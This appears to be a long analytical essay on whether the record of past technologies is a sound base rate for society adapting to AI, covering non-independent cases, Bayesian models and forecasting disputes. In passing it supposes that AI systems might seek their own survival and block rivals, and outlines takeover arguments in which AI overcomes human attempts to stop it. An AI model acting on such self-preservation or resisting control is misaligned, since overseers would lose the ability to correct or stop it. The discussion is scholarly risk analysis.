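Rough arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 33 peoples named fathers after their children, and that a third of all peoples had husbands living with the wife's family. If the customs were unrelated, 11 of the 33 would be expected to have both. If the 33 peoples were independent, 22 or more would have both by chance about once in 10,000 tries. If they were really eleven groups of three copies each, the nearest equivalent to 22 of 33 would be seven groups of eleven, and seven or more would have both by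 chance about once in 26 tries.

Anthropologists eventually responded by choosing their cases more carefully. Murdock and White (1969), in *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample*, began with more than 1,250 societies. They clustered neighbouring societies whose cultures were so alike, through borrowing or recent common origin, that no world sample should include more than one of them. An earlier study had grouped these clusters into 200 larger provinces, and they generally took one society from each province, usually the one that ethnographers had described best. They dropped two provinces because the records were too vague, split two that were too varied internally, and left out fourteen that were too similar to another province, which left 186 societies.

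George Murdock knew from experience that a casually chosen sample can cover areas unevenly. His sample of 250 societies, published in 1949, had no cases from 75 of the 186 areas and at least three from each of 34 others.

Murdock and White reduced Galton's problem by discarding more than a thousand societies, but the 186 in their new sample were still only partly independent. They thought that 85 of these were free, or nearly free, of influences from a common origin, because no other society in the sample spoke a language that had split from theirs in the past 2,000 years or so. The other 101 had closer relatives in the sample.

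### Countries as cases

Many researchers now use countries as their cases, and countries come in groups too. Suppose someone collects data on every country in Europe and Africa, about a hundred, and finds that those with colder winters spend more on pensions. The correlation would be strong and the p-value tiny. But the countries form two blocs that differ in many ways, so the sample is closer to two cases than to a hundred. With only two cases, any two characteristics that differ between them are perfectly correlated.

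Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, measured how often researchers overlook links between nations and how this affects their results. Nations tend to resemble their neighbours, because ideas spread locally and the climate is similar. They also tend to resemble nations that share their ancestry, even distant ones. Tonga and Tuvalu are more than 1,500 kilometres apart, but their languages and customs are similar because both descend from a Polynesian population that lived over a thousand years ago. For measures such as income per head, inequality and traditional values, proximity and shared ancestry often explained more than half of the variation between nations.

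Claessens and colleagues then reviewed 100 articles that compare nations, choosing the 50 on economic development and the 50 on cultural values with the most citations per year. Researchers tried at least once to control for links between nations in 42 percent of the development articles, but in only 8 percent of the values articles. The articles contained 4,308 separate analyses, and researchers tried to control for these links in about 5 percent of those on development and 1 percent of those on values. Recent articles were no more likely to include such a control than older ones, and articles in more influential journals were, if anything, less likely to.

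To measure how often treating linked nations as independent produces false positives, Claessens and colleagues simulated data for 236 nations. Each data set had two variables with no causal connection between them. In some sets, nearby nations had similar values for each variable, and in others, nations with related languages did. A sound test at the usual significance threshold should find a relationship in about 5 percent of such data sets. An ordinary regression found one in up to 77 percent when proximity explained 80 percent of the variation in both variables, and in 36 percent when shared linguistic ancestry explained that much.

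The usual remedies did little to help. The table gives the share of data sets with strong links between neighbours in which each method found a relationship that wasn't there.

| Control | False positives |
|---|---|
| None | up to 77% |
| Latitude, longitude or language family | over 50% |
| Conley standard errors, a common correction for distance | over 40% |
| Continent | 35% |
| A model of how similarity falls with distance | 23% |
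| Average of the supposed cause within 2,000 km | 6% |

The last method also hid real relationships. When Claessens and colleagues added a true correlation of 0.3 to the data, the method had less than an 80 percent chance of detecting it, while the distance model had a chance of 80 percent or more. When the cases were linked by shared ancestry instead, none of the simpler controls reduced false positives much, and only a model built on the family tree of languages removed them.

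Controlling for continent fails because it removes the differences between continents but leaves the links between countries on the same continent. Zambia, Tanzania and Morocco are all in Africa, but Zambia and Tanzania are neighbours with similar terrain and resemble each other more than either resembles Morocco. Sorting technologies by century or by industrial revolution also leaves links within each group, so a researcher who treats the members as independent will still be too confident.

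Claessens and colleagues also reanalysed twelve published findings. They drew on the 47 articles in their review that had available data, stopped when they had reproduced twelve results, and registered the list before testing any of them with controls. For each association, they then calculated a 95 percent credible interval, the range that, according to the model, has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value. With controls for proximity or ancestry, the interval included zero for six of the twelve. Four of those six concerned economic development and two values.

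An interval that includes zero means the data are compatible with no association, but it doesn't show that there is none. Claessens and colleagues mostly tested the simple correlation near the start of each article, and the articles' later, more careful analyses might hold up better. They say they can't reject the original claims outright.

### Random noise as a historical cause

Economists' research on *persistence* is the work most like an argument from past technologies. They ask whether events from centuries ago still affect the places where they happened. For example, German towns that attacked their Jewish residents after the Black Death gave the Nazis more votes in 1928, and districts of Peru that once had to send conscripts to the mines are poorer today.

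The evidence for such claims looked very strong. Economists often judge a result by its *t-statistic*, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A value of about two meets the usual 5 percent threshold, and persistence studies routinely reported values of four or more.

In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Kelly (2019) suspected that geography was inflating these figures. Imagine a map that shows each town's average income as height. Rich towns tend to be near other rich towns, so the map has gentle hills and valleys. A map of medieval heresy trials would have them too. Even if the trials had nothing to do with income, their hills would often happen to line up with the hills or valleys of the income map, and a regression would show a strong relationship.

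Kelly tested 27 studies with *spatial noise*, random numbers that vary smoothly across the map. One test, which was possible for 26 of the studies, replaced the proposed historical cause with noise. In half of those 26, noise explained the modern outcome better than the proposed cause in roughly a tenth of the runs or more. In the study of medieval attacks on Jews, noise did better in 53 percent of runs.

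Kelly also replaced the modern outcomes with noise. The original study of Peru found a 28 percent gap in household consumption across the old conscription boundary. When Kelly gave households random consumption figures that varied smoothly across the map, 70 percent of the runs had a gap at least that large in either direction. Kelly concluded that only about a quarter of the 27 results were robust.

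In a later paper with the same title, Conley and Kelly (2024) extended the list to 30 studies and revised the method. Timothy Conley had devised the correction for distance that performed poorly in the simulations by Claessens and colleagues, and the new method is meant for data with stronger links than that correction can handle. It has two steps:

1. Fit a flexible surface to the map, so that broad patterns such as the gap between northern and southern Italy don't pass for the effect of a historical event.
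2. Divide the places into a few large clusters, usually four, and calculate the standard error as if only the clusters were independent.

Large clusters work better than small ones because most places in them are far from the border, so outcomes in one cluster are only weakly related to outcomes in the next. But larger clusters also mean fewer clusters, which makes the test much stricter. With four clusters, a t-statistic has to reach 3.2 to meet the 5 percent threshold.

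Conley and Kelly checked the old and new methods by replacing the historical cause with noise and measuring the false positive rate, which should again be about 5 percent. With the methods of the original studies, the rate was above 10 percent in 21 of the 24 studies they could check. With the new method, it was between 4 and 9 percent. Most of the original studies had reported p-values of around 0.001 or lower, but under the new method only two of the 30 results met the 5 percent threshold.

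One of the studies has 17,644 observations in four clusters, but its effective sample size isn't four, because each cluster's average draws on thousands of people. Conley and Kelly use the clusters to calculate the uncertainty. One of their simulations better shows how much information links can remove. It has 250 imaginary towns, with links about as strong as those in real data. The variance of the towns' average is about 20.5 times what it would be if they were independent, so the 250 towns give as much information about the average as about 12 independent ones would.

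Neither paper claims to have refuted the studies it covers. Conley and Kelly say that history's lasting effects may be as powerful as their proponents believe or as trivial as most historians suspect, and that the available data can't settle the question. They also tested only one regression from each study, and others in the same study may be sounder.

### The dispute over the remedy

Critics of Claessens and colleagues mostly accept that nations are linked but disagree about what to do about it. Wolfer and Koplenig (2024), in *Leakage explains the apparent superiority of Bayesian random effect models*, argue that the simulations favoured the models Claessens and colleagues recommended. Claessens and colleagues used a table of how close each pair of nations is to generate the artificial data, then gave the same table to the recommended models but not to the others. When Wolfer and Koplenig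 removed this advantage in a preregistered test, the recommended models did no better than most of the others.

Claessens and colleagues replied in *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process* that the common controls fail whether or not anyone has a better model. They are right, and the criticism doesn't affect their most important result, because the 77 percent comes from an ordinary regression that didn't use the table. They also say that a model should do well when its assumptions match how the data arose, but a researcher with real data doesn't know how the data arose. The criticism is therefore more serious for the reanalysis of the twelve findings, which relied on the recommended models. If distances between capitals and between languages are poor measures of how nations influence each other, the reanalysis may have wrongly cast doubt on some of the six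 doubtful findings and missed problems in some of the other six.

*Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) argues against correcting for links by default. It distinguishes between links that cause *confounding*, where something the nations share produces a false association, and links that are only a *nuisance*, where the estimate is right on average but less certain than it looks. It treats Galton's problem as a special case of confounding. Its simulations show that an automatic correction can remove a bias, add a new one, make the estimate more or less precise, or change nothing.

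Removing what neighbouring countries have in common can make an estimate more biased. Suppose a country builds railways partly because its neighbours have them and partly because it is already rich, and a researcher without data on early wealth wants to know whether railways make countries prosperous later. If the researcher removes whatever neighbours have in common, the remaining differences in railways come mostly from early wealth. The estimated effect of railways then includes even more of the effect of early wealth.

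Akaliyski had already made a similar case against automatic correction in a commentary on the 2023 study. Claessens and colleagues, in their *Reply to* Akaliyski, welcomed the discussion but thought the commentary misread them in places and overstated the danger. The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests, because Claessens and colleagues had also told researchers to set out their causal assumptions and choose controls to suit them. Careless correction may be a risk, but the review of 4,308 analyses suggests that it is much rarer than making no correction at all.

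### What carries over to technology

The 77 percent figure is the chance of finding a false association between two variables, so it doesn't apply to the argument from past technologies, which uses only one variable, the share of transitions that ended in adaptation. A simple average like this is more exposed to links between cases than an association is. Links distort the uncertainty of an association only to the extent that both variables cluster, but clustering in the outcome alone fully affects the uncertainty of an average. If cases come in clusters of six and each variable has a correlation of 0.5 within clusters, the variance of an estimated association grows by a factor of about 2.3, and the variance of an average by a factor of 3.5.

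Confounding doesn't threaten a base rate. If 24 out of 24 transitions succeeded, that is the rate in the record, whatever the reason. Links between the cases are then a nuisance in the sense used in *Non-Independence of Nations*, and the right response is to be less certain. Confounding becomes a problem when someone explains the successes, for example by saying that societies coped because technologies spread slowly. Kelly could compare medieval attacks with random noise as explanations for Nazi votes because the votes differed from town to town. If every town had voted the same way, no test could have told the two explanations apart, and the same is true of explanations for 24 identical successes.

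Finer outcomes, such as the length of a wage slump, do vary, but historians who used them would face Galton's problem in full. Like Africa and Europe, the ten transitions before 1750 and the fourteen after it differ in many ways at once. Someone who found that the later ones went more smoothly might credit elected governments, but the two groups also differ in wealth, literacy, medicine and the quality of the surviving records, so comparing them is close to comparing two cases.

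The share of information that other fields lose to links between cases doesn't carry over to technologies either, because smaller samples have fewer pairs and so lose a smaller share at the same average correlation. In Conley and Kelly's simulation, an average correlation of only about 0.08 between pairs of the 250 towns removes 95 percent of the information. By the formula for effective sample size, the same correlation would leave 24 technologies with the information of eight or nine independent cases, a loss of about 64 percent.

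Researchers who compare nations can also measure how closely their cases are linked, using the distance between two capitals or the number of branches between two languages on a family tree. Nobody has a comparable measure for technologies. Dates are a poor substitute. Lean production and the Internet belong to the same century, but neither led to the other. The computer would be impossible without writing, which came about 5,000 years earlier.

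There is no standard discount for linked cases to borrow from the fields that have checked. Half of the twelve findings that Claessens and colleagues retested survived, as did about a quarter of Kelly's 27 and two of Conley and Kelly's 30. Both the strictness of the tests and the strength of the links vary, so these figures are a poor guide to how much of the technology record would survive.

Murdock and White's approach may be the most useful to borrow because it doesn't require measured distances or varied outcomes. They chose cases for their independence and tied each to a particular community at a particular date, since customs recorded in different places or centuries can't show how one society worked. Lipsey and colleagues chose their 24 technologies for other reasons, and most aren't tied to a single place. A historian who followed Murdock and White would replace many of the modern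 transitions with ancient ones and give every case a place and a date. For example, the three-masted ship might be recorded as a success in Lisbon in 1550 or a failure in Tenochtitlan in 1521.

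## Whether shared institutions weaken the record or make it more relevant

Replacing modern transitions with ancient ones would make the cases more independent but less like the AI transition. AI is arriving in countries whose courts, parliaments and regulators have already dealt with the computer and the Internet. Optimists can therefore reply to the small-sample objection that, if the same institutions will handle AI, forecasters need to know how often those institutions succeed rather than how often institutions have succeeded across all of history. Many cases handled by the same institutions measure that rate well, and the shared causes that trouble sceptics make those cases relevant.

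Statisticians treat predictions for a group already in the data and predictions for a new group as separate problems. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, consider data with several measurements on each person. A researcher can predict another measurement on someone in the data from that person's own results, but needs data on many people to predict a measurement on someone new. One of their methods needs at least 39 people to give a 95 percent prediction range that rules anything out, however many times each person was measured. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use the example of children's test scores from several classrooms. They study predictions for a child in a new classroom, and call prediction for a classroom already in the data "a fundamentally different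 inference problem".

AI belongs to an *old cluster* if the institutions and other causes that shaped some group of past outcomes will also shape AI's outcomes, and to a *new cluster* if they won't. The small-sample objection applies fully only if AI belongs to a new cluster.

### A model with two levels

A simple model shows how much this distinction matters. Suppose history is divided into periods whose institutions are either sound or unsound. No transition fails in a sound period, while each transition in an unsound period has an independent 50% chance of failing. The share of sound periods, *s*, is unknown, and every value from 0 to 1 starts out equally plausible. The record holds four periods with six successes each.

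A sound period always produces six successes, and an unsound one does so with probability (1/2)^6, or 1/64. If a share *s* of periods are sound, the chance that any one period produces six successes is

*s* + (1 − *s*)/64 = (1 + 63*s*)/64

For four periods, this is raised to the fourth power. High values of *s* make the record much more probable, so they become more plausible. The average value of *s*, weighted by how well each value accounts for the record, is

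∫*s*(1 + 63*s*)^4 d*s* ÷ ∫(1 + 63*s*)^4 d*s* ≈ 0.831

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. A new period therefore has a 16.9 percent chance of being unsound. Its first transition fails half the time if it is, so the risk is about 8.5 percent.

For another transition in one of the four old periods, the question is whether that particular period was unsound and got lucky six times. The probability is

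∫(1 − *s*)(1 + 63*s*)^3 d*s* ÷ ∫(1 + 63*s*)^4 d*s* ≈ 0.004

Half of that is 0.2 percent. The estimated risk from the same 24 successes is therefore about forty times higher if the next transition opens a new period.

Adding successes to the old periods barely lowers the risk in a new one. Even with a thousand successes in each, the risk would stay above 8.3 percent, because there would still be only four periods. Lowering it to 1 percent would take about 48 periods, all apparently sound.

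All these inputs are illustrative. No historian has measured how often unsound institutions fail, and the even division into four groups of six is for convenience. The table varies only the failure rate in unsound periods.

| Failure rate in an unsound period | Risk in an old period | Risk in a new period |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 8.5% |
| 25% | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 3.2% |

If unsound institutions fail only one time in ten, belonging to an old period gives almost no advantage. Six successes would often occur in a period with unsound institutions, so they are weak evidence that the institutions are sound. The optimists' reply is strongest if unsound institutions fail often enough for a few cases to reveal them.

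A forecaster who can't tell which kind of period AI belongs to has to take a weighted average of the two risks. With the original inputs, even a 10 percent chance of a new period raises the overall risk from 0.2 to 1 percent, and a 50 percent chance raises it to 4.3 percent.

### Institutions that earlier transitions left behind

Transitions also change a period's institutions, which the model treats as fixed. Industrial Britain eventually passed factory laws, legalised trade unions and set up national insurance. Railways, medicines and aircraft each prompted governments to create inspectors or regulators. *The Industrial Revolution, Politics and Public Policy* (Tony Blair Institute, 2019) describes modern democracy as partly a product of the inventions that began the Industrial Revolution. Someone who loses a job to software today may be able to claim unemployment insurance, which no weaver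 had in 1820. If such institutions last, later transitions are more likely to go well than earlier ones.

Learning of this kind is a form of dependence, because how one transition goes affects the odds in the next. Cases linked this way are not 24 separate tests of one fixed rate, as sceptics point out, but the link favours optimists because an average over the whole record would overstate today's risk. Hardship can also provoke reforms that make the next transition easier, provided the society survives it. If that were the main link, outcomes would be negatively correlated, and the formula for effective sample size would give more than 24 cases.

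A record of uniform successes can't show whether the odds improved. If the first of 24 transitions had a 30 percent chance of failure and each later one had half the chance of the one before, the probability that all 24 succeeded would be 51 percent, and the 25th would be almost perfectly safe. If the risk instead started out negligible and doubled each time until it reached 30 percent at the 24th transition, the probability would still be 51 percent, because multiplying the same 24 numbers in a different order gives the same product. But if the doubling continued, the 25th transition would have a 60 percent chance of failure. A constant risk of 2.8 percent per transition also gives a 51 percent chance of a perfect record.

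Evidence of learning therefore has to come from outside the tally. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a comparable case, in which a self-driving car has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. They think engineers should count the winter record only in part. In their example, an engineer is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult conditions make up 9 percent of summer driving and 14 percent of winter driving. Given that confidence, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 failure-free summer ones.

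Even this discounted value levels off. After 200 safe summer scenarios, adding 1,000 from the winter raises the guaranteed confidence that the car meets its safety target from 84 to 90 percent, and further winter driving adds little. Part of the reason is the engineer's doubt about whether summer is as safe as winter. Applying the record of past technologies to AI requires a similar reason to believe that conditions are no worse. Unemployment insurance and experienced regulators are reasons to think so, but AI may also strain them more than earlier technologies did, and nobody has a count of difficult conditions that would settle the matter.

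Institutions can also decay. In *How Progress Ends*, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey looks back over a thousand years to explain why some societies flourish after rapid technological change and others fail. He told The Innovator, in *Interview Of The Week*, that there is "no recipe that allows you to be done institutionally", because institutions have to adjust whenever technology changes. Frey is mostly concerned with stagnation, and a stagnant society can keep functioning with people in control. But his argument undermines the idea that institutions that coped with one technology are ready for the next.

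Some writers think the institutions have already begun to decay. According to a 2024 essay in Phenomenal World, the social and political basis of the growth wave that began with information technology in the 1980s is eroding. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes democracies under pressure from rival political systems, corporate lobbying and disinformation. Neither work measures this decay, but even a small chance of it would change the forecast. In the two-level model, a 5 percent chance that an old period's institutions have become unsound since its last success would raise the risk from 0.2 to 2.7 percent.

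### What early industrial Britain can tell us

In the Financial Times column *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* (2026), Sarah O'Connor finds it perplexing that people who argue about AI and jobs often argue about Engels' pause. The wage data are patchy, and they leave out much of what people fought over at the time, such as child labour, health and working hours. Early industrial Britain also had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state. She sees little reason to expect wages to behave today as they did then.

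The institutions differed greatly. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote before 1832. Workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, and factory owners in the same area reportedly agreed not to hire anyone who had quit another mill. By 1820, handloom weavers' real earnings had fallen to about a quarter of their earlier level.

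Excluding countries with different institutions helps optimists, because a long wage slump in a country where most people couldn't vote or strike is a poor guide to one where they can. But it also removes successes from the record. If Britain in 1800 is too different to serve as a warning, then the steam engine, the factory system and the early railway can't be used as reassurance either.

British women gained the vote on equal terms with men only in 1928, and the modern welfare state dates mostly from the 1940s. Only five of the 24 technologies clearly arrived after that: the computer, lean production, the Internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology. At least two of those transitions are unfinished, though transitions to some older technologies, such as the motor vehicle, were still under way. A period with two completed successes provides much weaker evidence than one with six. In the two-level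 model, if the three earlier periods keep their six successes each but the current one has only two, the risk for another transition in the current period is 3 percent. With three successes it is 1.5 percent.

O'Connor adds that voting rights, unions and the welfare state were arguably "eventual social responses to the industrial revolution". That supports the case for learning, but the responses came late, which is a problem for optimists. Acemoglu and Johnson think prosperity became widely shared only after about 1850, too late for most people who had been weavers when the power loom spread. If AI requires institutions that nobody has built yet, people living through its early decades may miss the shared gains, as most of those weavers did, even if later generations benefit.

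The cotton industry also shows how a forecast can fail within a single period. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historians John and Barbara Hammond, who wrote that resistance to spinning machines ended after the riots of 1779 because the growing cloth trade soon absorbed the workers they displaced, often into weaving. Many economists concluded that machinery would always be this painless. Then the power loom arrived in the same country and industry, under much the same laws, but this time the weavers had no booming trade to move into. In 1819 the economist David Ricardo assured Parliament that machines did not reduce the need for workers. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind.

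Even the first of these two cases caused more hardship than the Hammonds thought. In *A historical episode of job destroying technology*, published in Past & Present, the historian Benjamin Schneider estimates that hand spinning employed about 700,000 people, or 8 percent of Britain's population, most of them women. The new factory districts didn't have enough work to replace the lost jobs, and widespread unemployment and underemployment lasted into at least the 1830s. Economists who generalised from spinning to weaving were relying on a case that looked like a success partly because people had overlooked those who lost out.

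Neither change counts as a failed adaptation, but the two-level model can't represent what happened to the weavers, because it assumes that nothing goes wrong in a sound period. The optimists' argument works only if AI arrives under the same institutions as recent technologies and those institutions can meet the demands it places on them.

### How to tell an old cluster from a new one

Waiting to see whether society adapts to AI would be a poor test. Suppose someone thinks the transition is equally likely to belong to an old period, with a 0.2 percent risk of failure, or a new one, with an 8.5 percent risk. If the transition succeeds, the probability that it belonged to the old period rises only from 50 to 52 percent, because success was likely either way. A failure would raise the probability of the new period to 98 percent, but too late to be of much use. The test has to use smaller outcomes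 that appear earlier.

Medical statisticians use early results in this way when they borrow data from old trials. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (Wang, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) reviews 218 methods for carrying evidence from one group of patients to another. In 164 of them, the weight given to the old data depends on how well they agree with the new data.

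*On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues, 2023) includes a worked example from a trial of a drug for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease. The trial drew on data from 179 patients who had received a placebo in eight earlier trials. Because those trials differed, the original researchers counted their results as if they came from only about 43 patients, 11 of whom improved. Neuenschwander and colleagues then put a 75 percent weight on this history and 25 percent on an assumption that ignores it and treats every rate of improvement as equally likely.

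Suppose four of the first six new placebo patients improve. That result has a 4.3 percent probability if the history applies and 14.3 percent if it doesn't, so the weight on the history drops from 75 to 47.5 percent. In the actual trial only one of the six improved, which raises the weight from 75 to about 88 percent. Six patients are enough to change the weight considerably because the probability of each result differs between the two assumptions.

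A comparable test for AI needs outcomes that would differ between an old and a new cluster, and the law provides some. According to an article in Lawfare, American social media platforms at first removed deepfakes that people reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, because only copyright had a specific law behind it. China passed rules against deepfakes in 2022 but often applied them poorly. So far this looks like an old cluster, because existing law reached the new technology and left a gap that legislators could recognise and fill.

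*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that AI will make law "selectively redundant" because its makers, regulators and courts will lose the ability to hold it to account. Good evidence for this would be a case where legislators pass a clear rule and regulators try in earnest to enforce it, but can't find anyone able to make the system comply. If this kept happening in countries with capable courts, it would be a strong sign of a new cluster. Slow legislation wouldn't be evidence, since the law was slow to catch up with factories too.

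Work offers a second test of whether AI belongs in an old cluster. If it does, people who lose jobs to AI would draw on unemployment insurance for a while and then find other work, as many did after computers arrived. If AI took the new jobs as well, unemployment claims would not end while the wages that fund the insurance shrank, a combination existing institutions have little experience with. That outcome would also fit Kulveit and colleagues' claim that AI removes institutions' need for people, which would put AI in a new cluster if true.

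Whether shared institutions weaken the record or make it more relevant could depend on the outcome. Courts and regulators might handle unsafe AI products much as they handled unsafe cars, in which case AI product safety would belong with those earlier cases. But a court that can make a company withdraw a faulty product may have no way to stop a government from replacing most of its officials with AI, so success with product safety would be little evidence of whether people can keep control of the state.

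## How much weight the base rate deserves against arguments specific to AI

A forecaster can get a base rate by counting the relevant, independent cases, but AI has features of its own that could change the outcome. The forecaster can account for an argument about those features by multiplying the base rate by a number, but that number is hard to choose.

### Combining the two in odds

A 2 percent chance that society fails to adapt means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Under Bayes's rule, new evidence multiplies these odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if society fails to adapt than if it adapts. Suppose Kulveit and colleagues' argument that AI may end institutions' need for people has a ratio of 5. The odds of failure then become 5 to 49, which is a probability of 5/54, or about 9 percent.

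The same argument has a bigger effect when the record holds fewer independent cases. The table starts from the estimates that Jeffreys's prior gives.

| Independent successes | Failure probability from the record | Odds of failure | Probability after a ratio of 5 | Ratio that would make failure as likely as adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2% | 1 to 49 | 9% | 49 |
| 4 | 10% | 1 to 9 | 36% | 9 |
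| 1 | 25% | 1 to 3 | 63% | 3 |

With so few cases, the result depends heavily on the prior. Two people who both give the argument a ratio of 5 can end up at 9 and 63 percent because they count the past differently. The next table applies that ratio to three priors.

| Prior | 24 successes | 4 successes | 1 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 17% | 50% | 71% |
| Jeffreys | 9% | 36% | 63% |
| One failure in 100 imaginary cases | 3.9% | 4.6% | 4.8% |

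The highest figure is about four times the lowest with 24 successes, and fifteen times the lowest with one. Someone who thinks the record contains a single case can therefore reach almost any conclusion about AI by choosing a prior, and the history has little effect on the result.

Nobody can measure the likelihood ratio from the record either, because that would require knowing how often a feature occurs among technologies that societies failed to adapt to, and the list contains none. The record does show how often a feature occurs among successes. None of the 24 technologies could replace people in most kinds of work, so under Jeffreys's prior the chance of finding that feature in a success is 2 percent. With no failures to examine, the chance of finding it in a failure comes from the prior alone, and is 50 percent. The ratio would then be 25, and the probability that society fails to adapt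 to AI would be 34 percent.

But the steam engine also did something that none of the ten technologies before it had done, and the same calculation in 1780 would have given a 34 percent chance that society would fail to cope with it. Every technology on the list was new in some way, so applying this method to each of them would have predicted eight or nine failures by now. A high ratio is therefore justified only if the argument identifies a mechanism for failure, as the warning about Challenger's seals did.

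A forecaster can also easily use the same argument twice. Someone might decide that AI's ability to replace people makes most of the record irrelevant, cut the number of cases from 24 to one, and then multiply the odds by 5 because AI can replace people. The first step alone gives 25 percent and the second alone gives 9 percent, but together they give 63 percent. A forecaster who cuts the number of cases because past transitions depended on one another can still multiply the odds by 5, since the two steps then have separate reasons.

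AI-specific arguments can also lower the estimated risk. Some people expect AI systems to learn human values because they learn from human data. Others expect AI systems that want to survive to stop anyone from building deadlier ones. An argument like these with a likelihood ratio of 1/5 would cancel a worrying one with a ratio of 5. A forecaster who counts only the worrying arguments will overstate the risk.

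### Why long arguments earn small ratios

Most arguments that AI will be catastrophic have several steps, each of which can sound plausible and still be wrong. AI has to become far more capable than people, acquire goals that conflict with theirs, and overcome their attempts to stop it.

A simple model shows how this affects the ratio. Suppose that if AI will lead to failure, someone is certain to find a convincing argument that it will. If AI won't lead to failure, any such argument must contain an unnoticed mistake. Suppose also that each step has a 10 percent chance of containing one. The ratio for a one-step argument is then 1/0.1, or 10. With three steps, the chance of at least one unnoticed mistake is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent, and the ratio falls to 3.7. It is 2.1 with six steps and 1.4 with twelve.

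People would probably find a convincing twelve-step argument whether or not its conclusion was true, so finding one is weak evidence. From a base rate of 2 percent, a one-step argument would raise the probability of failure to 17 percent, but a twelve-step argument would raise it only to 2.8 percent.

The 10 percent is only an illustration, and the number of steps depends partly on how someone presents the argument. A critic could split one step into three without making it any less likely to be true. The ratio should therefore depend on how many claims lack independent support. If researchers confirm half of the steps by experiment, the argument could be wrong in fewer places and deserves a higher ratio.

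### Where the outside view earned its reputation

The *outside view* means forecasting from the record of similar cases, while the *inside view* means forecasting from the details of the case itself. People who distrust long arguments usually prefer the outside view. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid the foundations for this distinction in 1979, and Kahneman later developed it with the management scholar Dan Lovallo.

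Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells an example from Kahneman's own experience. Kahneman was on a team developing a curriculum for Israeli high schools, and its members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. One of them asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and the curriculum was rarely used.

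Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the idea into a procedure called *reference-class forecasting*. A planner chooses a class of past projects broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in it. For roads, the class contained 172 completed projects. One in five had overrun its budget by more than 32 percent, so a planner willing to accept a one-in-five risk of an overrun should add 32 percent to the estimate. In 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the equivalent figure for rail to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh and estimated that it would cost £400 million. The line's promoters expected to spend about £320 million, including an allowance for optimism.

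This reputation transfers poorly to the 24 technologies. Road schemes resemble one another far more than bronze resembles the Internet, and there are many more of them. If 172 independent transitions had all gone well, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.7 percent, instead of the 11.7 percent for 24. Flyvbjerg accepts that the outside view can miss outcomes without precedent, and that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues say in *Reference class forecasting* that questions remain about the method's validity and limits even for construction projects.

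*The outside view* describes research by Lovallo and others on private equity, in which forecasts from a reference class did better than forecasts from a few analogies the investor already knew. A short list of famous technologies may be closer to those analogies, which reference classes were meant to replace, because examples like electricity and the Internet come to mind easily.

In the best-known failures of the inside view, people underestimated how long their own projects would take or how much they would cost. These errors of optimism are weaker evidence that people exaggerate dangers. The outside view can correct for either bias, but it needs a good reference class.

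Reference-class forecasting also allows for the details of a case. The curriculum expert's colleagues asked whether their team was better than the earlier ones, and the expert thought it was slightly worse. Flyvbjerg lets planners depart from the standard figures if they have evidence that they forecast costs better or worse than their predecessors. As in the odds calculation, the forecaster starts with the class and then adjusts for evidence about the case.

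### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), tried to find out why people weigh base rates against arguments specific to AI so differently. They ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement. Eleven sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts worried about it spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing.

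The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 percent at the start to 0.12 percent by the end. The worried participants' median fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about opinion in general.

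The outcome was also much narrower than failed adaptation. It covered only human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. A society that survived but lost control of its institutions would not count. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, whose other estimates were close to the worried group's, thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

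The two groups started from different base rates. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction seemed unlikely from the outset. The worried group started from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and expected people to be in similar danger once AI was far more capable than they were. In odds, 20 percent is about 200 times as high as 0.12 percent, so if both groups had started from the same base rate, they would have had to disagree about the strength of the AI-specific arguments by that factor.

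The groups also disagreed about whether extinction or survival requires a long chain of events. Three sceptics named the number of steps needed for extinction as their main disagreement with the other side, while several worried participants thought that many things had to go right in turn for people to survive. Both groups were using the same arithmetic, but the sceptics applied it to extinction and the worried participants to survival. If six things must go wrong for catastrophe to happen, and each has an 80 percent chance of going wrong once the earlier ones have, the probability of catastrophe is 26 percent. If six things must go right for people to survive, with the same probabilities, the chance of survival is 26 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 74 percent.

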